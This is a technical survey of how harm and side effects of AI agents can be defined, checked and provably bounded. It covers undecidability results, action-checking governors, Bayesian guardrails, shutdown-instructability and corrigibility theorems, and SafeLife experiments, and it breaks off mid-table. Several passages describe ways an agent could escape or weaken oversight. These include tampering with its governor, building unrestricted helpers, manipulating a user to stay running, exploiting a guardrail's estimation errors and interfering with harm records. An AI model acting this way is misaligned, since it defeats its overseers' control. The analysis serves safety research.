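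Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a set of runs, as opposed to one that each run meets or fails by itself. In computer security, for example, a program keeps a password secret if changing the password makes no difference to what outsiders see, and nobody can establish that from one run. Counterfactual harm also depends on comparing runs, but both runs must have the same chance events. If a tester tries the default action the next day, those events may differ, and the cat may be asleep. Only a simulation can replay the same events with a different action.

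Part of Beckers and colleagues' definition is easier to check. Once somebody has set the default utility, the inspector can see from the recording whether the person ended up below it. Whether the robot's action caused the shortfall again depends on what would have happened otherwise.

The inspector needs more than a pair of runs to check a reachability measure. Breaking the vase has a deviation of 0.5 only if no sequence of actions leads back to an intact vase, so the inspector needs a map of every possible transition between states. Recordings show only transitions the robot has made, so no number of them can rule out a way back. If the robot could mend the vase perfectly with a tube of glue in the room, the deviation is zero, even if no recording shows the robot touching the glue.

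| Definition | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|
| The robot never breaks the vase | One run, up to the moment the vase breaks |
| The robot leaves the room as it found it | One complete run |
| The vase breaks in at most 1 run in 100 | Many runs |
| Counterfactual harm | One run, and what would have happened under the default action |
| Harm relative to a default utility | One run, the default utility and a causal model |
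| Relative reachability | The baseline state, and every possible transition between states |
| Benign world-model | The world-model, and how outside events depend on the agent's actions |

### What a trial can settle

In the two-treatment trial described earlier, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, because the trial shows only that 50 per cent recover untreated and 80 per cent recover with either treatment. Each patient belongs to one of four groups, and the table shows how 100 patients would divide among them at each end of that range.

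| Group | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 50 | 30 |
| Live only if treated | 30 | 50 |
| Live only if untreated | 0 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |

The treatment harms the third group. That group cannot exceed 20, because only 20 patients die after treatment, and it can be empty, because the disease may have killed all 20 of them. In general, if a share p of people do well under the default action and a share q do well under the agent's action, the share harmed lies between

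*max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q)*

A bigger trial would measure the 50 and the 80 more precisely without narrowing the range between 0 and 20.

More information about each patient narrows the range for the share harmed. Suppose the treatment is the one that kills allergic patients, and a test identifies the fifth of patients who have the allergy. Half of them would live without the treatment and none live with it, so the lower and upper limits on the share harmed in this group are both 50 per cent. Everyone else survives the treatment, so both limits for them are zero. The share harmed overall is therefore exactly 10 per cent.

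Without such a test, a cautious inspector could assume the most harm consistent with the data. Richens and colleagues observe that one can calculate tight upper bounds on harm when the causal model is unknown. Here, the inspector would assume that each treatment harms 20 per cent of patients. An agent with a harm aversion λ above 1.5 would then leave every patient untreated, although one of the treatments harms nobody.

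Upper limits are more useful when bad outcomes are rare. If a vase ends up broken in 1 delivery out of 10,000, the robot cannot have caused more than that one breakage, whether or not the cat would have broken the vase anyway. An engineer who proves a strict enough rule about single runs therefore also gets a limit on harm, without using counterfactuals. This doesn't work for a hospital that treats dangerous illnesses, because many of its patients will die whatever it does.

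### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

It is also difficult to find out how much harm an agent expects to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a "grounded" AI, one that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. Even then, observers can learn only a range for its counterfactual harm gap, the harm it expects from a decision relative to a default. An AI that knows both recovery rates exactly might expect the treatment to harm nobody, or to harm a fifth of the patients. If it only maximises recovery, it will prescribe the treatment in either case.

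The formula printed in the paper's theorem appears to contain an error. For this example it gives 30 to 50 per cent, which is the range for patients who would live with or without treatment. Replacing the chance of recovery after treatment with the chance of death gives the correct range of 0 to 20 per cent.

An appendix to the paper defines a second measure, the causal harm gap. It is the probability, in the AI's own model, that the other action would have led to harm, given that somebody took the default action and no harm followed. The two measures cover the same victims, but the causal harm gap expresses them as a share of the people who would be unharmed under the default action. In the disease example, these are the patients who recover untreated. They make up half of all patients, so the possible range doubles to between 0 and 40 per cent.

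Past behaviour may also reveal little about what an AI will do under new conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI has learned the effects of treatments A and B, and doctors consider using it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the existing data equally well. For the new patients, one model predicts success rates of 20 per cent with A and 80 per cent with B, while the other predicts 80 per cent with A and 40 per cent with B. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

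The paper proves that if people tell the AI that something has changed but not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision. This is a problem for every definition of safety. For example, a robot that left the vase intact in every recorded run might break one in a room with a different layout.

### The cost of working out the answer

Even an inspector with a complete causal model may need a long time to decide whether harm occurred. Beckers and colleagues state that this is at least as hard as deciding whether one event caused another, which is DP-complete. DP is a class of problems that require determining both whether one thing exists and whether another does not. DP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

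Much of the work in applying Halpern's test for causation is finding which facts to hold fixed. If the proposed cause combines several events, the investigator must also show that no smaller set of those events would pass the test.

The obvious method is to try every set of facts. In the example of the car that hits the fence, the model has three variables besides the action and the outcome, so there are 8 sets to try. With 50 variables there would be about a thousand trillion sets. Beckers and colleagues expect the models people use in practice to have few enough variables that a program can check every set. That expectation is reasonable for a single accident on a motorway, but less so for an agent that has edited thousands of files that other programs depend on.

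Reachability takes a lot of computation to check for a different reason. Checking whether the robot can get from one state to another is fairly quick for a given number of states, but the number of states grows very fast as objects are added. A room with ten vases, each whole or broken, and two positions for the robot has 2,048 states and about 4 million pairs of states. With 20 vases, it has about 2 million states and over 4 trillion pairs. Checking a recording against a list of forbidden states takes much less computation, because the inspector looks at each step only once.

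### No checker works for every agent

Before they switch an agent on, designers would like to know whether it will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program can answer this question correctly for every possible agent.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that somebody has a perfect harm checker, and then describe a program with two steps:

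1. Run some other program, T, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T stops, harm someone.

Suppose a program runs another program, T, and does harm if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could then determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so there is no perfect harm checker.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists. The checker would have to prove or disprove his conjecture to decide whether this two-step program is dangerous.

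A more intelligent checker would have the same limitation. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that every machine must obey the laws of physics. As far as physicists know, those laws do not allow any machine to compute something that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot.

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is about harm, but it doesn't depend on how harm is defined. If the program's second step breaks a vase instead, the program has a side effect only if T stops, so a perfect side-effect checker would also solve the halting problem. Measuring the size of the side effect doesn't avoid this, since the deviation would be 0.5 if T stopped and 0 if it didn't.

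The same construction works for benignness. A world-model could run a few more steps of T after each episode and start predicting reward from the computer's memory once T had stopped. It would be benign in every episode only if T never stopped.

Jilk reached a similar result in 2016 in a different way, using Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's. The theorem states that if some programs compute something with a given property and others don't, no program can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Jilk requires that a standard rule out some histories but always leave a good action open to an agent whose history is good so far. He concludes that no automatic procedure can check every agent against such a standard.

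Jilk's proof seems to assume that at least one program meets the standard. His requirements do not quite ensure this, since a good action might always exist without any program being able to find it, but the assumption is harmless for ordinary rules. His rules concern only the agent's own actions and observations, so his result covers even the kind of rule that is easiest to check in a recording.

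Fox disputes this use of Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. On this view, it may be possible to decide whether a machine is contained or moral. But Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof uses the halting problem directly, so it holds for any class of agents that includes all their two-step programs, though developers can choose a narrower class.

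### Checking a smaller class of agents

These proofs concern a checker that must work for every agent, so they don't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Jilk gives the example of an agent that never acts, which is easy to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted classes of programs, for instance in train scheduling.

The simplest restriction is a time limit. If the two-step program can run T for at most a million steps, a checker can run T for that long and see whether it stops. Similarly, an agent that takes a limited number of actions, with a limited time to choose each one and a limited set of possible observations, has a finite number of possible runs. A checker can in principle go through them all, but there may be too many to check in practice. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of observations,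 and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years.

Restricting the agent's memory helps more. If the delivery robot chooses its action from the present state alone, it doesn't matter how it got there, so the checker has only four states to examine. If the robot can also remember ten yes-or-no facts, the checker has 4,096 combinations of state and memory to examine, which is still easy. Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for it in principle, but even one gigabyte has far more possible contents than any checker could examine.

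A checker can apply any of the definitions in a small finite model, so undecidability is not a reason to prefer one definition to another. To check a rule about single runs, it follows the agent through every state the agent might reach. To check for harm, it runs both the agent and the default action with the same chance events and compares the results. To check reachability, it computes which states can be reached from which others.

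Avoiding harm is harder to check than avoiding side effects because it requires more information. To check a rule against breaking a vase, a model has to predict when the vase will break, and engineers can test those predictions against recordings. To check for harm, the model also has to predict how each person would have fared if the agent had acted differently, and no recording can confirm that.

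A time limit also excludes later effects. A robot that puts the vase on a conveyor belt in its last permitted step passes any check that ends at that step, even if the belt smashes the vase a moment later.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes as a way to contain a superintelligence because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if people want machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their objection is strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for simpler agents such as a delivery robot. Many useful agents are in between. For example, a coding agent writes programs in general-purpose languages, but its owner can run each program with a time limit and without a network connection.

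### Checking one action at a time

Jilk also considers checking each action just before the agent takes it. A separate program, which he calls a deontological governor, receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action. If the rules permit the action, the governor lets it through; otherwise it substitutes a permitted one. It only has to check one history at a time, not everything the agent might ever do. Engineers could prove once that the governor works, and the proof would still hold after the agent learns something new.

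Rules about single runs are the easiest to enforce. To enforce "never enter the square where the vase stands", the governor needs only the robot's position and its proposed move. To enforce a limit on harm, it would have to predict how the neighbour would fare after that move and after the default action. But the simple rule covers only that square, so it no longer protects the vase if somebody moves it. Jilk argues that to be certain a set of rules produces good outcomes, engineers would need a complete model of the physical world and a way to predict how people respond to the agent.

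Undecidability becomes a problem again if the agent can start other programs. The governor would have to decide whether a new program will always obey the rules, and Jilk notes that no general method can decide this. He suggests requiring every new program to run under the same governor, which would also prevent an agent from building an unrestricted helper of the kind Armstrong described. However, the new programs would need the same inputs and outputs as the original agent. Jilk is also not sure a governor could always tell whether the agent had installed the new governor properly. The rules would also have to forbid tampering with the governor.

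Verifying only part of an agent is easier than verifying all of it, but the result may mean very little. Jilk imagines a component that reports, before each action, whether the agent will choose a good or bad one. If the designers build it to report "good" every time, they can easily prove that it complies with a rule requiring good intentions, regardless of what the rest of the agent does. He has a similar worry about real designs in which engineers verify the agent's high-level decisions but not how it interprets sensor data or carries out its plans.

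A proof about the whole agent would avoid this problem, but the engineers would have to redo it whenever they changed the code. Jilk expects the proof to be especially hard for agents that learn, because it has to cover every history the agent might learn from.

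## What can be proved about agents that learn

Several researchers avoid part of the difficulty Jilk sees in proofs about learning agents by proving something about an agent's objective, or about how it updates its beliefs, instead of about its code. Their theorems hold whatever the agent learns, as long as the assumptions are true. But many of these agents are idealised, and some would need more computing power than any real machine has.

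### An objective that avoids needless harm

Richens and colleagues begin with a modest requirement. They call an action a strictly harmful if some alternative a′ serves the user at least as well on average and does less expected harm:

*E[U | a′] ≥ E[U | a] and E[h | a′] < E[h | a]*

Here U is the user's utility and h is the counterfactual harm relative to the default action. Giving treatment 2 is strictly harmful, because treatment 1 saves just as many patients and kills nobody who would have lived untreated. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent that maximises it may choose a strictly harmful action.

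Their Theorem 2 concerns the harm-penalised utility V = U − λh:

*For every λ > 0 and in every environment, maximising the expected value of V is never strictly harmful.*

To prove this, suppose the agent chose a although a′ was available. Since a′ has at least as much expected utility and a smaller penalty, it has a higher V than a, so the agent was not maximising V.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern factual objectives, which depend only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. Each is a function J(a, x, y) of the action a, the circumstances x and the outcome y. Examples include a patient's survival and an investor's return minus a penalty for risk.

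Both theorems require the user's utility to depend on outcomes. For any two of the actions concerned, the best outcome of one must be better for the user than the worst outcome of the other:

*max U(aᵢ, x, y) > min U(aⱼ, x, y)*

This condition fails for a patient who would rather get treatment and die than go without it and live. The theorems also involve a shift in outcomes, after which the same actions have different effects. The agent may retrain after the shift, but its objective stays the same.

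- **Theorem 3:** If the condition holds for the default action and one other action, then some shift makes the user's own expected utility a strictly harmful objective.
- **Theorem 4:** If the condition holds for the default action and two others, then for every factual objective there is a shift that makes it strictly harmful.

To prove these results, Richens and colleagues show that the same data can be consistent with different amounts of harm. They construct a causal model in which a person's outcome under one action is unrelated to her outcome under another. They then adjust the background factors to change what share of the people who do badly under an action would have done well under the default. The success rate of each action stays the same, so a factual objective ranks the actions as before. If two actions serve the user equally well but the objective ranks one higher, some adjustment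 makes that action the more harmful one.

As worded, Theorem 4 seems to need an exception. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, but an agent that maximises it never does counterfactual harm, because harm is measured against the default action. The exception matters little in practice, since such an agent is useless.

Alice's investment shows how a factual objective can fail. Without intervention, its expected return is 100 dollars. Her assistant can enlarge the investment, cancel it or make a harmless trade that adds 10 dollars. If the designers want the assistant to choose the trade, they might score its actions by Alice's expected return plus a bonus of 2,000 for making that trade. The trade would then score 2,110, compared with 2,000 for multiplying the stake by 20.

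Then the market changes, and the trade costs Alice 10 dollars instead of earning her 10. The trade still scores 2,090, so the assistant still makes it, no matter how much it trains on the new market. The trade is now strictly harmful, because leaving the investment alone would earn Alice 10 dollars more and do no harm. An assistant with a harm aversion λ above about 12 would leave the investment alone.

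### How little "strictly harmful" rules out

Before the market changes, multiplying Alice's stake by 20 is not strictly harmful under the definition, even though it could lose her thousands of dollars, because no other option has as high an expected return. Cancelling the investment is strictly harmful, even though it gives Alice her money back. It returns 80 dollars and does an expected harm of about 51 dollars, while the 10-dollar trade has a higher expected return and does less expected harm.

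The same problem arises with doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Richens and colleagues modelled these and found that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the benefit. The most effective dose still does not count as strictly harmful, because the lower dose does slightly less good.

Theorem 3 is also narrow. An agent that maximises the user's expected utility never has a better alternative to its choice, so it can choose a strictly harmful action only when that action ties with another in expected utility. If treatment 2 saved one more patient in a million than treatment 1, giving it would no longer be strictly harmful, although it would kill almost as many people as before. Theorem 4 does not depend on ties in the same way. For example, Alice's assistant chooses an option that is plainly worse for her.

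Theorem 2 shows that V is a suitable objective, but it doesn't show that a learning agent could calculate it. To maximise V, an agent needs to know the expected harm of each action, and it can't work this out from success rates alone.

### In the limit and at every step

A guarantee for an agent that is still learning has to specify when it applies. A guarantee in the limit means that the agent will eventually stop failing, but it doesn't specify by when. The theorem about the boxed agent's world-model is a guarantee of this kind.

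A guarantee at every step covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its first action. It usually allows a small probability δ that the agent fails at some point. The two kinds can be written as follows:

*In the limit: P(from some step onwards, the agent never fails) = 1*

*At every step: P(the agent never fails) ≥ 1 − δ*

The second kind is stronger than a guarantee that each step has a small probability of failure. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each of 100 independent steps has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

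A guarantee that holds only in the limit is often good enough for performance, because a slow start does little lasting damage, but it offers poor protection against irreversible harm. *Calibrating Conservatism* bounds the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This falls between a guarantee of eventual performance and a guarantee against irreversible harm.

### Avoiding events that have never happened

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) wanted an agent that would avoid bad outcomes its designers could not list in advance. They prove one guarantee that holds at every step and two that hold in the limit.

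The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, from most to least probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among these models is highest. The closer β is to 1, the more models the agent considers and the more pessimistic it becomes.

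Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. It is more likely to ask the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more reward. It always asks if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

An event E in this framework can be anything that a program could recognise from the history so far and the next action, within set limits on time and memory, even if nobody has written that program. The theorem assumes that the agent's world-models include the true environment, μ, and every other world-model within the limits on time and memory. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

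Theorem 11 uses a second world-model, μᴱ, which matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero for ever. If w(μᴱ) is its starting weight, the theorem can be put as follows:

*P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μᴱ)*

An event that happens through the mentor's choice of action does not count as caused by the agent. The proof has four steps:

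1. Until E happens, μ and μᴱ make the same predictions, so evidence never changes the ratio between their weights.
2. The weight of μ probably never falls very far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
3. If β is close enough to 1, μᴱ therefore stays among the models that the agent considers.
4. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a different policy, or asks the mentor if every policy has a value of zero.

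Cohen and Hutter explain the second step with a bet. The reciprocal of the true model's weight behaves like the price of a share from which nobody can expect to profit. The probability that this price ever multiplies by c is at most 1/c, because otherwise a buyer could make money on average by selling when it did.

Suppose E is "the vase breaks" and μᴱ starts with a weight of one in a million. To be 99 per cent sure that the robot will never be the first to break the vase, its designers need to set β to at least 0.99999999.

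The designers don't have to repeat this for every object in the room. If the weight of μ stays high enough to protect the vase, it also protects against every other event whose μᴱ started with at least the same weight. The agent can therefore avoid many side effects that nobody listed. It also avoids harmless novelties, such as driving down a new corridor, because they are unprecedented events too.

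Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They do not say how long either will take.

Theorem 11 doesn't cover kinds of harm that have happened before. If the mentor has already broken several vases, "a vase breaks" is no longer unprecedented. Breaking one particular vase is still unprecedented, but a more specific event may start with a lower weight and so require more pessimism.

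The agent may also take an action more often than the mentor does. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased, which would be unlikely to happen if the mentor made every choice.

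That certainty is an unprecedented event. If the agent is pessimistic enough, Theorem 11 implies that the mentor will probably make the last flip needed to produce it. So the agent can bring an event within one action of happening and leave the final action to the mentor. This is harmless with coins, but a mentor in charge of something dangerous might not realise how close the agent had brought it to failure.

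### Bounding the probability of a specified harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for designers who already know which harm they want to prevent. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause that harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The designer can define harm as any event that either happens or doesn't, such as counterfactual harm or a broken vase, but someone still has to supply data about it.

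Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to an agent consulting a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent averages the members' predictions, the others may outvote the one who is right. If it always follows the most alarming prediction, it never underestimates the harm, but a very implausible theory can stop it from doing anything. Bengio and colleagues use the most alarming prediction among the plausible theories.

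The guardrail ranks the theories by their current weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the delivery robot has three theories about the short way.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will pass cleanly | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The floor is slightly slippery | 0.3 | 0.02 |
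| The robot is wider than it measures | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.062. With α = 0.2, the guardrail discards the third theory and estimates the chance as 0.02. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three and estimates 0.5. If the limit is 0.1, the robot may take the short way under the weighted average or with α = 0.2, but not with α = 0.05.

Proposition 4.5 guarantees the estimate at every step. Let p be the weight that the true theory had at the start. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step and for every action:

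*true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept*

The proof uses the same bet as Cohen and Hutter's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δp, which is more than α. The combined weight of all theories cannot exceed 1, so in that case the guardrail always keeps the true theory. The highest prediction among the theories it keeps is therefore at least the true probability.

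If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.00005. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to guess its starting weight.

Proposition 3.3 gives a guarantee in the limit for observations that are independent and all come from the same distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted probability of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Eventually, the true theory becomes the most probable and so has the largest weight. Any theory with a larger product than the true theory must then predict a higher probability of harm, so the guardrail no longer underestimates the true probability. Nobody knows how many observations this will take, and an agent that learns from its own changing behaviour does not satisfy the assumption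 about the data.

Even Proposition 4.5 doesn't limit the probability of harm over a whole run. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of harm, have a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The designer would have to set the limit at 0.2 per cent per action, and also allow for δ, to hold the total risk over 25 actions to 5 per cent.

The guardrail was tested on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and lost the game if its reward exceeded a threshold. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely lost but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often lost. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The values of α that the proposition allows may therefore make the agent nearly useless, and the proposition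 gives no useful guarantee for more practical values.

The data can also mislead the guardrail. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records it. They agree until the recording fails, and then the data favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. The boxed agent has a similar problem with its memory. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference with the records as a harm in itself. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps the right theory until the first interference, and can reject the action that would cause it.

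In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It is intended partly as a guardrail for other agents, and the bound suggests how it could decide which actions to block. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights of the theories. Neither proposition covers errors in those estimates, and Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent might learn to exploit such errors.

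### Deriving harm avoidance from shutdown

A person who can stop an agent may not need it to calculate harm at all. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study an agent that acts, may then receive a request to shut down, and acts again. They call its policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the user requests shutdown, the agent and any helpers it has created will certainly shut down.
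- **Vigilance:** the user always requests shutdown when, given what she knows, she would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** the user's expected utility if the agent shuts down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

Without the last condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Write U for the user's utility and U₀ for what it would be if the agent shut down. Proposition 6 is:

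*If a policy is shutdown instructable, then E[U] ≥ 0.*

If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant user requests shutdown and the agent obeys, so she gets U₀. Otherwise, she expects to do at least as well as U₀ if the agent continues. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution ensures that E[U₀] is not negative.

Carey and Everitt describe this as avoiding harm to the user, but they don't prove that counterfactual harm is zero. Suppose a medical agent proposes treatment 2, and the neutral level is the patient's expected utility without treatment. The treatment raises her chance of survival, so a vigilant patient has no reason to stop it. The policy satisfies all three conditions, but one patient in ten dies who would have lived untreated. The proposition also doesn't cover harm to anyone except the user.

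It also allows some manipulation of the user. In one example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates the user into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user might let the agent continue if the cure benefits them more than the manipulation harms them.

Carey and Everitt explain why obedience matters even when an agent understands what the user wants. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. It has worked out her preferences well enough to stop whenever stopping would benefit her. If she comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour makes her worse off than shutdown would. Their Theorem 14 shows that a policy ensures obedience and vigilance if and only if it avoids this problem under every change in the user's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

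They also give an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. Applying it directly would require the user's true utility function, and an agent that had this function could simply maximise it. They suggest approximations, including attainable utility preservation and future-task penalties to promote caution, so this approach may depend on a side-effect measure after all. The proof also requires the user to be vigilant with probability 1, which is a demanding condition for someone supervising an agent all day.

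### Low impact as one of five ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds low impact into the agent's objective. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. His agent has five goals, in order of priority:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting,
2. keep the off switch working,
3. tell the truth,
4. have a low impact, and
5. do the task.

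The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, *α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅*. The weights differ enough that a lower goal cannot outweigh a serious failure on a higher one. If B is the largest possible size of the task score, the weights for low impact and the task must satisfy

*|c| × α₄ > 2B × α₅*

where c is a number between −1 and 0. The task can never change its own score by more than 2B, so an impact of size |c| always outweighs it.

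Nayebi measures impact with a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe everything. For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares the value it expects now with the value it expects after the action. The impact is the average size of these differences.

Ordinary side-effect penalties let good performance on the task make up for side effects. Under this ranking, no level of task performance can make up for side effects that affect the auxiliary goals by |c| or more. The fourth goal therefore works more like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule than like an ordinary penalty.

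The baseline may also cause problems, because Nayebi assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. In the Sushi world, the agent might therefore stop the belt to reduce its measured impact. The first goal offers some protection, since the agent would have to ask first.

Theorem 1 covers a single round with exact scores. It shows that the best policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimises impact before it considers the task. Nayebi then uses Carey and Everitt's proposition to show that the person's expected utility is not negative if the overseer is vigilant and the environment is cautious.

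Theorem 3 covers T rounds and allows for errors in the learned scores and in planning. Let ε be the combined error, γ the discount, and C a number that gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get wider. The theorem states:

*P(the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)*

This limits the probability of failure over the whole run, so it is a guarantee at every step. However, its assumptions are much stricter than they look. Each safety margin must exceed

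*2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)*

The condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, because one of the margins is smaller than α₄ and the sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. By comparison, Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996.

With γ below 1/9, the last factor in the bound is more than 400 million for a run of only ten rounds. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless the combined error is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the safety margins. Nayebi concludes that only the ordinary problem of learning accurate scores remains, but ordinary learning methods are unlikely to be that accurate.

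The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds is even weaker. It holds only if the expected task score during safe behaviour never falls below B, the highest possible score, and even then the formula allows no error. The single-round version is more useful because it allows a small error whenever safe behaviour has a positive expected task score.

### The guarantees compared

| Result | What it limits | Main assumptions | When it holds | What can still happen |
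|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Harm that the agent could avoid at no cost to the user | The agent knows the expected harm of each action | Whenever the agent maximises V | Great harm for slightly more benefit |
| Cohen and Hutter, Theorem 11 | Events that have never happened | The true environment is among the world-models, and a program could recognise the event | At every step, with a probability that approaches 1 as β does | Familiar harms, and events that the mentor completes |
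| Bengio and colleagues, Proposition 3.3 | Underestimates of a specified harm | Independent observations from one distribution | After an unknown number of observations | Harm before then |
| Bengio and colleagues, Proposition 4.5 | Underestimates of a specified harm | The true theory starts with enough weight for the chosen α | At every step, with probability at least 1 − δ | Small permitted risks that add up over a run |
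| Carey and Everitt, Proposition 6 | The user's average loss | The agent obeys, the user is always vigilant and shutdown is safe | On average, for a fixed policy | Harm outweighed by benefits, and harm to other people |
| Nayebi, Theorem 3 | Unapproved actions, lies and impact | Very small errors and γ below 1/9 | At every step of a run of T rounds | Harm that the auxiliary goals do not register |

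## Testing a definition on running agents

Many of these theorems concern idealised agents, so researchers also run agents and count what goes wrong. The count depends on the definition they use, so a tester who looks for harm and another who looks for broken rules can report different numbers for the same run.

### Harm in a model of drug doses

To apply their harm formula to doses of aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues used a statistical model, based on the pooled results of randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will ease at each dose:

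*y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε*

Here a is the daily dose in milligrams, y is the reduction in symptoms and f is a smooth curve. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random around their averages, and ε is all other random variation. The patient's utility is y and the default action is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if her symptoms would have eased more without it.

An agent that ignores harm chooses 19.3 mg a day, while one with a harm aversion λ of 100 chooses 17.3 mg. Achieving the 90 per cent cut in expected harm mentioned earlier reduces the treatment effect by 2 per cent. Reducing the effect by 0.2 per cent is enough to halve the harm.

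These figures cover only the symptoms in the model. If a patient's symptoms improve but the drug makes her too restless to sleep, the formula counts no harm, because sleep isn't part of y. The figures also assume that ε would have been the same at another dose, which the trials cannot test. To estimate how a patient would have done without the drug, the formula changes the dose and keeps θ₁, θ₂ and ε fixed, so ε cancels out of the comparison. If ε would have differed, the trials could still have produced the same data, but the expected harm would be larger.

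Richens and colleagues also tried a risk-averse rule like the one in Alice's investment example. In the original model, results varied more at higher doses, so this rule also chose lower, less harmful doses. A tester who saw only those choices might conclude that the rule avoids harm. They then changed the model so that untreated patients' results varied a great deal and this extra variation shrank as the dose rose. At every level of risk aversion, the rule now chose a dose that did more harm and less good than the most effective dose.

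### Side effects in SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds contain only a few objects each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a more complicated world for testing side effects, a 26-by-26 grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, an empty square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. One careless move can therefore wipe out a whole pattern or start one that spreads.

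The agent earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue target square and one for each red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The test measures how much the agent disturbs these patterns when nobody has told it to leave them alone.

The baseline is inaction. Some boards contain spawners, which produce new yellow cells at random, so inaction can lead to many different states. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore run the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and do the same with an untouched copy. They calculate how often each square held each kind of cell on the two boards, then how far cells would have to move to turn one board's averages into the other's. Moving a cell a short distance counts for little, while adding or removing one counts as much as moving it all the way across the board.

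Some agents trained with no penalty, and others with a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results for removing red cells on boards with spawners. Each agent played each of 100 boards 10 times. The scores are averages over these games, and the highest possible score is 1.

| Penalty | Task score | Disturbance of green cells | Disturbance of yellow cells |
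|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
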